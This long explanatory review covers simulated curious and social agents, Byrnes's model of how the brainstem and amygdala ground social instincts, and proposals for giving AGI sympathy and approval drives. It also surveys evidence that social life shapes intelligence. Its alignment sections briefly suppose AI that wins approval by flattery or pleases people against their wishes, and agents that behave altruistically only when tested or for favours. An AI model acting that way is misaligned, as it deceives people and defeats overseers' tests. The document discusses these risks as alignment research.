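The chicks and the agents had the same surroundings, so chicks must bring something to the chamber that these agents lack. It could be an innate attraction to certain sights or a better way of learning. Pak and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in memory, decision-making and action rather than vision, because similar artificial visual systems have learned to recognise objects from new angles in these chambers. The rocking object may also have been a poor target for curiosity, because it repeated the same movement every six seconds, whereas the object in the earlier imprinting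 experiment moved without a repeating pattern.

### Telling a partner from an object

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, tested curiosity in a world where other agents don't stand out. They adapted the perceptual crossing task, an experiment in which two people each use a mouse to move an invisible marker around a circle. A person feels a buzz when their marker crosses any of three things:

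- the partner's marker, in which case the partner feels a buzz too
- the partner's "shadow", which follows the partner at a fixed distance and gives the partner no buzz
- a stationary object that only this person can detect.

At any one instant, all three feel the same, so people can find each other only by how the buzzes change with what they do. They succeed, often by taking turns, and spend most of their time together.

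In the simulated version, an agent can step left, step right or stay still. It observes its own position, whether it has just crossed something, its last action and its last reward. A small network predicts whether a crossing will occur at the next step and reports its confidence, *p*. The curiosity reward depends on whether the prediction turns out to be right:

reward = 1 − p, if the prediction was right

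reward = pⁿ, if the prediction was wrong

The exponent *n* controls how sharply the reward for an error rises with confidence. If *n* is 4, a correct prediction at 60% confidence earns 0.4 and an error earns 0.13. At 90% confidence, a correct prediction earns 0.1 and an error earns 0.66. An agent with a poor predictor therefore does best by making correct predictions, and one with a good predictor does best by finding situations that prove the predictor wrong. Fernando and colleagues compare this to a scientist who sets up an experiment to contradict a strong prediction.

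Each reward setting had five runs. Under curiosity alone, the agents strongly preferred each other for a brief period early in training, but the preference didn't last. They ended up repeatedly crossing an object and moving away, whether or not the object was their partner. In sample episodes, reward built up faster when an agent interacted with its partner or the shadow. But the predictor always did poorly in some situations, and an agent could find these with a stationary object too.

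Fernando and colleagues then replaced curiosity with rewards for different kinds of mutual understanding. The imitation reward compares the first five of an agent's last ten steps with the second five. An agent earns it by producing a pattern of crossings through its own movement and then feeling the same pattern while it stays still, as would happen if its partner copied it. It also earns the reward for the reverse, feeling a pattern while still and then reproducing it. Rewarding similar behaviour alone wouldn't have worked, because two agents that did nothing would have earned the maximum reward.

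The next reward is looser, requiring only that what an agent does and what it feels afterwards depend on each other, as measured by mutual information. One half rewards influence, the connection between an agent's movements and the crossings it then feels while still. The other half, which Fernando and colleagues call impressionability, rewards the connection between the crossings an agent feels while still and what it does next. Each half is the mutual information over the last 20 exchanges minus that over the first 15 of those 20, so an agent gets a larger reward when the connection is growing. The reward uses only the agent's own movements and sensations, unlike the basic version of Jaques's influence reward.

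A third version keeps the same reward but adds a two-step delay between sensing and acting. The agents can then respond at the right moment only if they anticipate each other.

Under all three versions, the agents spent more time interacting with each other than with shadows or stationary objects. In one sense the rewards guarantee this, since a stationary object can't copy anyone or respond. The result is still an achievement because the program didn't identify which crossings involved the partner, although it did specify which of their own actions and sensations the agents should compare. Each agent also trained with only one partner, and Fernando and colleagues didn't test the agents with strangers or with people.

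Removing impressionability made no difference to the amount of contact. Two agents driven only to influence each other took turns doing so, and an agent close enough to influence its partner is also close enough for the partner to respond. Removing impressionability did matter in a task where only one agent can score points. At the start of each episode, that agent receives a signal indicating which half of the circle its partner should be in. It gains a point for every step the partner spends in that half and loses one for every step in the other. The partner can't see the signal and gets no points for being in either half.

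Without the social rewards, the partner didn't cooperate. With both halves of the reward, the first agent learned to guide its partner to the correct side by giving it rewarding interactions. When neither agent was rewarded for being influenced, the first agent had more trouble guiding its partner, and the two spent less time together. Fernando and colleagues see a use for impressionability when one party is a teacher and the other a learner. But only the first agent benefits from the points in this task, so the result equally shows that an agent rewarded for being influenced is easier to use. The team didn't test curiosity alone in this task, so it remains unknown whether curiosity would have made the partner just as easy to guide.

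### Why the results differ

Whether a curious agent seeks company depends heavily on what else is available. In the white room and the fish tank, companions were almost the only things that moved unpredictably. In the virtual nursery, a caregiver could respond to a gesture by sending a ball flying. On the circle, the partner and the object produced the same buzz, and the partner could not make anything more interesting happen.

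How surprising something is also depends on how well the agent can predict it. An agent that predicts poorly can keep being surprised by a stationary object, or by a ball trapped between two arms. A better predictor would stop being surprised by the object sooner, and might then turn to its partner. The perceptual crossing result is therefore weaker evidence about very capable agents than about simple ones.

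Timing may explain part of the contrast with the fish. Wood's laboratory stopped its agents' learning before testing them, while Fernando and colleagues describe how behaviour changed as learning continued. If they had stopped the learning early, when their agents preferred each other, they might have reported that curiosity produces social attachment.

In the curiosity experiments, agents make contact with others and sometimes prefer familiar company, but none of the experiments shows an agent helping another or caring how it fares. People may also seek contact for a different reason. Fernando and colleagues point out that infants become very distressed when a caregiver's face suddenly goes blank. An infant driven only to seek surprise should enjoy that, at least briefly. The distress fits a drive for mutual engagement better, although an infant could also be upset at losing its best source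 of interesting experiences.

### Do children need an innate pull towards people?

Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, a blogger on AI and neuroscience, have argued about the human case. Cannell thinks a few general drives can explain most human motivation. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he claims that people's desires for knowledge, status, influence and even fun all follow from empowerment, the capacity to affect one's own future. Curiosity comes first because an agent has to learn what its actions do before it can use them to control anything. Social ambition follows because much of a person's control over the future depends on other people. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for the related mechanisms of empathy, love and altruism.

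In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes objects that an infant can't work out which actions will leave it with more options later. Even adults often do things that increase their power without understanding why. A man who is quick to take revenge may benefit because others learn not to cross him, but he takes revenge because he is angry. Byrnes therefore thinks evolution supplied many specific drives that together resemble a drive for empowerment. Fear of heights is one, and he strongly believes a desire for status is another.

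In replies included in Byrnes's post, Cannell says he thinks infants learn from a general signal that rewards control over whatever hidden factors matter. The position of an infant's own arm is one such factor, and its parents' beliefs are another, because they determine what it can get and do. The signal rewards control over both in the same way, so the infant tries to control both. On this account, children come to understand their parents, and later to want status, for much the same reason that they learn to use their arms.

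In online comments, Byrnes also objected that curiosity has no direction. A curious mind could spend its life studying the colours of pebbles, or imagining Rule 110, a simple procedure that turns a row of black and white cells into endlessly complicated patterns. He thinks children also need an innate drive to pay attention to people, based on crude detectors in the brainstem. The face detector, for example, seems to respond to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* also describes evolution as steering human attention towards faces and voices.

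Cannell replied that infants hear so much speech that any competent learner would form a model of it, so a built-in speech detector could at most speed up learning. He also thinks empowerment escapes the Rule 110 problem, because imagining patterns gives no control over the world. He doesn't accept inherited differences in status-seeking as proof of an innate status drive. Genes might instead set how much weight a child gives to curiosity and to keeping options open at different ages, which would make some children focus on the world around them and others on their standing among friends.

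The simulations give Byrnes some support about curiosity. The infant that kept hitting a ball between its arms had found something like his pebbles, and so had the agents that kept returning to a stationary object. These results are less of a problem for Cannell's full position, since none of these agents was rewarded for empowerment. The influence reward on the circle comes closest, and it brought agents together. But it counted only what an agent felt while staying still, which ruled out the stationary object. Plain empowerment has no such rule, and an agent can control its buzzes more dependably with a stationary object than with a moving partner. Cannell notes that an agent could satisfy the simplest version of empowerment with a mirror, which responds perfectly to everything it does. He would measure an agent's control over the state of the world instead of over its own sensations. Whether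 that would favour people over objects probably depends on how much people can do for the agent, as it did in the virtual nursery.

Cannell also cites evidence from video games. In 2020, *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* compared artificial players with human ones in three Atari games and Minecraft. The variety of what players saw and the amount of information they gained were better predictors of human-like play than the game's score. Cannell has acknowledged that these two measures also fitted human play better than empowerment did. The finding supports the idea that people explore for the sake of exploring, but it does little to explain why they seek each other's company.

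Cannell and Byrnes disagree more about social skill than about caring. Cannell accepts that empathy and altruism are partly innate, though he stresses that they rely on a learned theory of mind. He also agrees with Byrnes that an AI could be highly competent without them. An agent driven by curiosity and empowerment might understand people extremely well but treat them only as useful things to control. Both therefore hope to copy human social instincts into AI, but Cannell expects to find a fairly small set of them, and Byrnes a much longer list.

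## How could human social instincts be copied into an AI?

To copy an instinct into an AI, someone has to understand it well enough to write it as code, and nobody yet understands compassion or the wish to be liked that well. Byrnes has been working on this problem since 2019. He focuses on what he calls brain-like AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans do, and the brain-like kind is a hypothetical version whose learning and motivation run on algorithms similar to the brain's. Its code would include a reward function, which its programmers could write however they liked. Byrnes hopes to find a good one by working out the equivalent that evolution gave humans.

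### A part that learns and a part that steers

In Byrnes's model the brain has two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, starts with random settings and learns everything it knows during a person's life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies in detail. It does fixed calculations on information from the senses and sends out rewards, which is why pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. An article in Asterisk endorses this model and likens the learning part to a neural network, which can learn almost anything but needs something else to set its goals.

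Not everyone accepts that the learning part starts from nothing. Byrnes expects connectionist neuroscientists, such as Randall O'Reilly, to agree with most of this idea, but he thinks most evolutionary psychologists believe that the genome supplies some concepts ready-made. If babies were born with a concept of being admired, evolution could have attached a reward to it directly, and much of what follows would be unnecessary.

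### How can a fixed circuit react to a learned thought?

Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute. You feel a jolt of pleasure, and you might have felt something different if he had said Fang. Some innate circuit must have reacted to the news. But your cortex represents that news as one of a huge number of learned patterns of activity, none of which is labeled. Your pattern for Xiu formed when you met her and looks different in everyone else's brain, so the genome can't specify a connection to it.

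This is the symbol grounding problem. The simulated agents in Cleanup and Harvest mostly avoided it because the program gave them data on what their neighbours had earned. An AI that built its understanding of the world from scratch would face the whole problem.

Byrnes sets out a possible solution in his 2024 essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It starts with the crude brainstem detectors that also figure in his dispute with Cannell. One reacts to small skittering things, so it responds to centipedes as well as spiders and misses a spider that sits still, but it works without any learning. Byrnes proposes that all the detectors for people, including those for touch and ways of walking, switch on one signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" (member of the same species) flag.

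A detector can't explain why people also get nervous when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them. For that Byrnes brings in small learning circuits, mostly in and around the amygdala, that monitor the cortex and try to predict how the steering part is about to react. They learn from their errors:

change in prediction = learning rate × (actual reaction − predicted reaction)

After a few encounters with spiders, such a predictor responds to webs, to the word "spider" and to the corner of the basement where the spiders were. Its output can also set off the nervous reaction when the detector hasn't fired. The unlabelled pattern in the cortex now has a label of sorts, because it repeatedly occurred with a reaction that the genome specified. In the same way, the flag for people can come on when someone just thinks of a friend.

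In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains why this kind of generalisation has to happen before the reward is calculated. If spiders made you feel bad only while you could see them, closing your eyes would make you feel better, and you would soon learn to deal with spiders that way.

The predictors also have to learn at the right moments. Someone who is daydreaming about a concert when a spider runs past could end up afraid of concerts. Byrnes thinks the steering part prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider before letting the predictor learn. When a person is just imagining or remembering, the predictor still produces output, but its learning rate drops to zero or near zero.

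The last step is the cleverest and the least certain. Besides concepts for things in the world, the cortex has concepts for bodily feelings, such as being tense or in pain. One predictor takes only these feeling concepts as input. While a person attends to their own body, it learns that feeling tense goes with being tense, which seems pointless. But when Zoe walks in looking tense, the flag comes on and, for a fraction of a second, disconnects the feeling concepts from the person's own body. The concepts settle on whatever fits the rest of the current thought, which is about Zoe, and the predictor signals tension. Since the flag is on, the steering part can treat this as Zoe's tension. The learning rate has to be zero at that moment. Otherwise the predictor would compare its output with the observer's calm body, register an error and gradually stop responding to Zoe.

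Byrnes cautions that this brief learned association between Zoe and stress is much less than empathy in the ordinary sense. The mechanism also limits what social instincts can react to. The steering part has built-in signals for pain, warmth and arousal, but none for saxophones, so it can respond to how Zoe feels but not directly to what she is looking at.

### Sympathy, approval and their hostile counterparts

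Once the steering part has a signal for someone else's feelings, it can turn that signal into a reward. Byrnes calls the circuit that does this the compassion/spite circuit. He draws it as a diagram, but as arithmetic it would be roughly:

reward = friend-or-enemy setting × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

The first term is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The second is the jump in alertness on noticing the person. It reflects how much seems to be at stake, so a boss's mood matters more than a neighbour's even if both are friends. The third is negative when the other person seems to be suffering. Byrnes sorts the resulting rewards into four kinds.

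| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when they are pleased with you and bad when they are displeased |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good and their pleasure feels bad | Provocation Reward: it feels good to upset them, which leads to picking fights |

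The circuit can't check what anyone is thinking about, so it is surprising that approval has effects of its own. Byrnes's explanation is that the circuit responds most strongly to eye contact, a face turning towards you, or somebody saying "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. A learner who gets his biggest social rewards when someone looks at him with pleasure will come to want people to look at him that way.

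Suppose Ben is at his desk thinking about lunch when his colleague Zoe swears at the printer. Her voice triggers a detector, the flag comes on, and Ben's attention moves to her. He understands paper jams, so his thought of Zoe includes frustration, and the predictor signals displeasure. With made-up values of 0.8 for friendship, 0.5 for arousal and −0.5 for Zoe's apparent pleasure, Ben's reward is −0.2, a mild discomfort. Thinking about clearing the jam makes him imagine Zoe relieved, which feels better, so he clears it. Putting on headphones would also have reduced his discomfort. Zoe then looks at him and thanks him. Eye contact raises his arousal to 0.9, her apparent pleasure is now 0.6, and his reward rises to about 0.43.

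Sympathy alone would only have returned Ben to how he felt before anything went wrong. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward explains why people often feel better than that after helping. After enough such episodes, Ben will want to help and to be seen as helpful, and these desires can persist afterward. If he clears a jam when the office is empty, he may picture Zoe's reaction and get a weaker version of the same reward, which Byrnes identifies with pride in *Social drives 2* (November 2025). He guesses that a typical person checks how they would look to others thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing.

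Byrnes also traces norm-following to Approval Reward. People adopt the standards of those whose approval they care about, which is why a 13-year-old will copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. A reader objected that this doesn't explain why people punish rule-breakers. The reader argued that punishing dishonesty wins approval only where people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes conceded the point and suggested that punishment starts with ordinary conflicts. If one sister pushes for sushi when the other wants pizza, the other gets angry. People learn from such conflicts that anger shows what someone cares about, and they can then win approval by getting angry at the right things. He admits that he hasn't worked out how the friend-or-enemy setting changes during this process.

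### How well does the neuroscience support it?

The separate parts have better support than the whole. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the third version of a preprint based on the essay, draws on research into visual detectors in the superior colliculus (part of the brainstem), how the amygdala learns from errors, and how the brainstem influences attention. Byrnes considers the innate detectors and the predictors practically settled. He is fairly confident about the steps that involve attention and reading other people's feelings, but describes the compassion/spite circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best.

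Nobody has found the circuit, but Byrnes guesses that the flag for people is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and he thinks the friend-or-enemy setting is probably somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. Hunger and fullness are produced by two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, so he suspects this setting is too, but as far as he knows no one has identified either of its groups.

Animal behaviour doesn't settle the matter. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and they free trapped rats, though only ones they feel friendly towards. The circuit would produce this behaviour, but Byrnes points out that a much simpler mechanism would too, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak.

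Research on people supports the general idea that others' feelings and opinions act as rewards, but it doesn't show how the brain does this. In an experiment that USC Dornsife describes, people came to care more about someone whose happiness had coincided with rewards for themselves, and the effect persisted after the rewards stopped. Byrnes similarly supposes that we come to see someone as more of a "friend" if they are around when good things happen, but ordinary conditioning would also explain the experiment's result. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, whom Estrada quotes in a university news report, describes pride as an internal reward that draws people towards acts others value. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history and have helped norms spread.

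In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the idea that humans inherit mental machinery specialised for rules, and prefers a cultural explanation. Her criticism doesn't necessarily undermine Byrnes's account, because he proposes that people inherit a desire for approval and learn the rules.

Much of Byrnes's own evidence comes from everyday experience, which can fit more than one theory. He used to think the more people admire someone, the more they want that person's approval. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake with that person, since a boss's praise can be thrilling even when the boss isn't especially admirable. Better evidence would come from tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its signals and studying each of those places. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help, and Byrnes thinks one is feasible within years.

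### Installing instincts or choosing goals

In 2022 Byrnes described two ways of making a brain-like AGI safe. On the "controlled AGI" path, designers decide what the system should want, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to make it want that. On the "social-instinct AGI" path, they give it an edited set of human social drives and let its goals develop. They would trust the result because they understood the process that produced it, even if they couldn't list the goals it ended up with. He summed up the second path in a formula:

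suitable innate social instincts + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

At the time he wanted researchers to pursue both paths. Either might turn out to be impossible, and elements of the two can be combined, since a system with social instincts could still have controls on it. The social path has a precedent because some humans turn out kind, whereas there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. By 2026 he had become much more pessimistic about control. He can't see how to take a goal stated in ordinary language, such as what people would want if they knew more, and install it in a brain-like system.

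*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether the human precedent matters so much. It argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours in their concepts or drives, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. If that is right, the safe motives that are easiest to build may look nothing like Ben's.

Editing the instincts is also risky. Byrnes would like to remove jealousy and strengthen compassion, and he would be surprised if the two shared much circuitry. But people's sense of fairness might come from the same reactions as jealousy, in which case an AI without jealousy might not care about fairness.

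### Three things an engineer would have to build

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that someone has already built a ruthless, brain-like AGI and asks him what reward function to use instead. He lists three ingredients.

The AI first needs concepts that match human emotions, with labels that the reward function can read. Byrnes sees three ways to get them:

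- Give the AI human-like emotions of its own, let it form concepts of them, and find those concepts in the way he thinks the brain does.
- Have it watch people, for example on YouTube, until it has formed concepts of their emotions, and then search its network for those concepts and label them by hand.
- Write the concepts by hand from the start.

He leans towards the second. The third hardly makes sense to him, because most of the work is connecting sadness to faces, funerals and everything else, and a system has to learn those connections. All three would benefit from a detailed working model of human emotions, which doesn't exist. With the second, the programmers would also have to decide whether to keep updating the labels once they are in place. If they do, a clever AI will eventually reach situations where the labels don't match what the programmers intended. If they stop, the AI's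 understanding will change and the old labels will no longer mean what they did.

Next, the AI has to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. The only plan Byrnes can think of is to copy the brain's approach. Programmers would add detectors for faces and voices, use them to direct the AI's attention, and probably make paying attention to people slightly rewarding. Good detectors are easy to build with ordinary machine learning, but choosing what triggers them is both a technical and a moral decision. Byrnes would have them respond to humans and not animals, arguing that most people want animals treated well and the AI would care about what people want.

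Finally, these thoughts have to produce something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and Byrnes again has one plan for this. Videos could supply sympathy, because they show an AI how people feel. For approval, the AI would have to do things for live people who could be pleased or displeased with it, because nobody in a video is reacting to it. Its designers could choose whose approval counted, though Byrnes notes that parents can't do this for their teenagers.

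Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward would disappear if the friend-or-enemy setting were always positive. Byrnes doesn't think an AI needs spite to stand up to a bully, since sympathy for the victim and some planning would be enough. But in his circuit, an agent recognises others' feelings through its own, so an AI that never felt spite might be bad at noticing it. He considers keeping spite at a very low level, allowing it only during training, or finding a workaround not based on biology.

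He wants both friendly rewards because sympathy alone might lead a powerful AI to make people feel good whether they liked it or not. An AI can also win approval by flattery, so he would add an innate dislike of being confused. He thinks this dislike, combined with Approval Reward, leads some people to take pride in getting things right and telling others, even when that annoys the listeners. His favourite design is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that would study the dangers of advanced AI and talk to people about them. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives look worse. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment-is-hard discourse seems alien*, he says he didn't mean to suggest that Approval Reward would definitely solve the problem.

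### What to build in and what to leave to upbringing

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal of this kind. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that AI should have something like maternal instincts. His reasoning was that people won't be able to dominate machines cleverer than they are, and that the only good example of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to build such instincts.

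The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li replied that this was the wrong framing, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby has very little agency. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, was more sympathetic. He saw Hinton's idea as a simple version of his own proposal to hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to humans. That would put him closer to Byrnes's controlled path, although he compares the hardwired objectives to instincts.

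*What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI* likewise treats parental care as evolution's solution to one special case of the problem, and stresses that the solution fails whenever parents neglect or abuse their children. A maternal instinct would also face the grounding problem, since the machine would need some way to identify which things in the world are its children and how they are doing. Byrnes thinks love doesn't need a separate design because the engineering behind it isn't interestingly different from that behind sympathy and approval.

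In 2017, David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued that an AGI modelled on the brain may need basic social drives to develop its mental abilities at all, and that the same drives could steer it towards being friendly to humans. These drives come before concepts and language, so designers would build them in first and then raise the AI in a human family. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already pointed out that a loving home only brings out kindness in a child because the child has machinery that responds to love. He argued that someone who could program that response could more easily program unconditional kindness.

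Byrnes agrees with Jilk and his colleagues about building in drives first, and expects that raising the AI in a loving family would probably work, but he doubts that this is practical. Computer chips run about ten million times faster than neurons, so even if they were ten thousand times worse at working in parallel, a brain-like AGI could live through twenty years of experience in about a week, though he stresses that the real figure could be much lower. Two thousand hours of live conversation would add nearly twelve weeks. He thinks an AI could do most of its social learning by watching people, with a smaller amount of interaction. One member of Jilk's four-person group has since decided that the group's approach isn't adequate, partly because human social instincts have proved so hard to reverse-engineer.

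*A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* also relies on development, but its robots acquire social abilities in stages, each supporting the next. In its simulations, what an agent learned from one kind of helpful behaviour carried over to another.

Cannell would rely more on selection. He has proposed growing whole societies of agents in closed simulated worlds that contain no hint of computers and give the agents no reason to suspect they are being tested. Researchers would watch how the agents treat each other and keep the designs that turn out most altruistic. They would still need a rough idea of how altruism works in the brain, but they could correct their mistakes by trial and error and wouldn't have to find every circuit first. The weakness is that they would be selecting on behaviour alone, and an agent that helps others only to get favours in return can behave just like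 one that cares about them. The tests would therefore have to include agents powerful enough not to need their neighbours' help.

The most hopeful view is that designers don't need to build in any special drive. According to *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, people constantly simulate what those around them want in order to get along with them, and a mild wish to satisfy those wants comes with the simulation. If this is right, an AI that became good at modelling people would need little more to care about them.

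Byrnes's model implies the opposite. In a brain that never stops learning, the predictors will correct a borrowed feeling that leads to no reward, unless something innate switches off the learning at the right moment. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, seeing a partner's hunger wasn't enough to make agents share. This gives his model some support, but those agents never had to imagine being hungry in the partner's place.

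## Why might social drives produce a human-like mind?

Plans like Byrnes's assume that a machine with drives like ours would be recognisably like us. Nobody has built such a machine, so the four arguments for this assumption rely on indirect evidence from the evolution of intelligence, comparisons of children with apes, the existence of kind people, and animals that evolved intelligence independently of us. The arguments support different kinds of resemblance.

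### Social life demands intelligence

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and thought they led the simplest lives of any animal in the forest. Food was plentiful, predators were few, and the gorillas mostly ate, slept and played. Yet apes in laboratories can solve hard reasoning problems. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) argued that apes need this ability for dealing with each other.

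In Nicholas Humphrey's view, life on Robinson Crusoe's island only became difficult when Man Friday arrived. Rivals react to an animal's plans, unlike the trees it climbs. An animal in a complex group therefore has to think ahead like a chess player, considering possible moves and the replies to each. Because its rivals belong to the same breeding population, each generation faces cleverer rivals if cleverer animals leave more offspring. Intelligence then keeps rising until social manoeuvring takes up too much time.

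Robin Dunbar made the idea measurable with the social brain hypothesis, which links the size of a species' groups to the size of its neocortex (the outer part of a mammal's brain). In *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), Dunbar counts more than 50 published analyses and reports that all but five found that brain size predicts group size. He attributes the exceptions to statistical mistakes. *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (2024) also supports a link between social life and cognition, across species and in individual development.

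Large brains can evolve for reasons other than social life, though. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, attribute primate brain size partly to diet as well as social life. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish, most of which live largely alone. Species in shallow water or on the seafloor, where food is richer and the surroundings more complex, had larger brains. The study found no link between brain size and measures of sociality.

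The arguments so far concern evolution, which enlarges brains over many generations. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the presence of other agents can also keep a learning agent improving. A lone agent in a small, unchanging world soon repeats the same actions in the same situations, so it sees nothing new and stops learning. Other agents can prevent this, because whenever one of them improves, the rest face a new problem. These problems also tend to be suitably difficult. A chess beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never get a reward to learn from, but two beginners can improve together.

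Rivalry alone eventually stops producing novelty. In two-player zero-sum games, highly skilled players end up choosing among a few strategies that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think endless novelty also requires lasting relationships, learning from others and a culture that accumulates through language. They acknowledged in 2024 that existing systems of interacting agents still failed to produce endless novelty.

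Put together, the argument runs:

1. Other agents pose harder problems than objects do, and they pose new ones as they learn.
2. A social drive keeps an agent among others, so it keeps meeting these problems.
3. Solving them takes a flexible, general intelligence.

Conclusion: an agent with social drives will tend to develop an intelligence like ours.

The evidence on whether social problems call for general intelligence is mixed. Humphrey wanted a laboratory test of social skill, perhaps with a computer-controlled "social robot" as the partner, and predicted that it would also test high-level intelligence. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) report this result from tests of 96 animals from six species, which counts against him. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and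 Dunbar (2022) found that primates known for deception and coalitions also tend to use tools and invent new behaviour, which supports him. They conclude that much of primate cognition is general-purpose.

Living in a group can also reduce the need to think. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that group living removes some sources of uncertainty and adds others. In the most tightly integrated societies, such as those of ants, individuals have evolved into specialised castes with smaller brains.

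Even if all three premises are true, they predict more intelligence, not a human kind of it. AlphaStar, an AI trained against a varied and constantly adapting pool of opponents, came to rival champion players of the video game StarCraft II. The result was a superb StarCraft player rather than a humanlike mind, and training it to win was enough, without a social drive. Eppe and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. Oudeyer argues there that each kind of intelligence fits the problems of its own environment, and that the human environment is unusual because culture keeps changing it. Ants also have rich social lives, but they don't face this kind of cultural change, such as having to learn new rules for new games.

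In his paper, Humphrey proposed that minds formed by social life would carry its habits into everything else. He gave examples of people trying to negotiate with things that can't negotiate. People pray and make sacrifices to change the weather. A gambler who has lost on red keeps betting on red, as if the wheel might give in. In experiments on abstract reasoning, people trying to discover a fixed mathematical rule often try to substitute their own. If social life produces these habits, other social minds might make some of the same mistakes. But Humphrey was interpreting anecdotes, and the gambler may misunderstand probability. An agent would also presumably pick up such habits only if its partners negotiated with it, which AlphaStar's opponents did not do.

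### A motive to share makes human thought distinctive

Living in groups is not enough to produce a human-like mind, since many social animals have not developed mathematics. In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky developed a theory of the mind that emphasised collaboration, communication and teaching. According to *(Re)Introducing Vygotsky’s Thought*, he saw the human environment as primarily social and cultural. The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello built on this with his account of shared intentionality, the human ability and motivation to form joint goals and joint attention that both parties know they share.

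Suppose two people are carrying a sofa upstairs. Each wants to get it to the top, and both know that they are doing it together. If one needs a rest, the other waits. A chimpanzee might understand that each person is trying to move the sofa, but on Tomasello's account it lacks the inclination to join in and share the goal. Human children have that inclination from around their first birthday, and it leads them into conversation, teaching and games with rules. Through these they acquire language, number and other knowledge that earlier generations worked out.

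*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known test of this view, by a team that included Tomasello. The team gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres and had grown up around people. The children, who were too young for school, should have outperformed the apes on every task if humans are cleverer in general, but only on the social tasks if humans have a special gift for learning from others. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

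| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social, overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The pattern fits the special-gift hypothesis well, but much of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from the three trials in which a demonstrator showed how to solve a problem. Without those trials, the lead would shrink from 38 points to 20. The theory-of-mind tasks were also quite basic, testing whether participants followed someone's gaze and understood what a person had tried and failed to do.

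Humans designed and ran all the tests, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these social tasks found no significant effect of having human partners, and that the children were shyer than the apes. They take more seriously the possibility that humans are especially good at understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%), but the children did better on the tasks that required working out a cause before acting, such as telling which of two containers had rattled.

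The tests also measured skill, not motivation. The apes may have been unable to copy the demonstrator, or they may have seen no point in it. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* discusses the possibility that differences in motivation explain why humans and apes imitate so differently. That explanation would help the argument, which depends on the children's advantage coming from something they want.

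The argument's first premise is that young children and apes are about equally good at reasoning about objects. The second is that a motive to share goals and attention draws only the children into language and teaching, and the third is that language and teaching produce the rest of distinctively human thought. If all three hold, an artificial agent with the same motive should develop in much the same way.

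In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) argue that cooperation can't be what sets humans apart from other primates, because monkeys and apes live in groups to cooperate against dangers such as predators.

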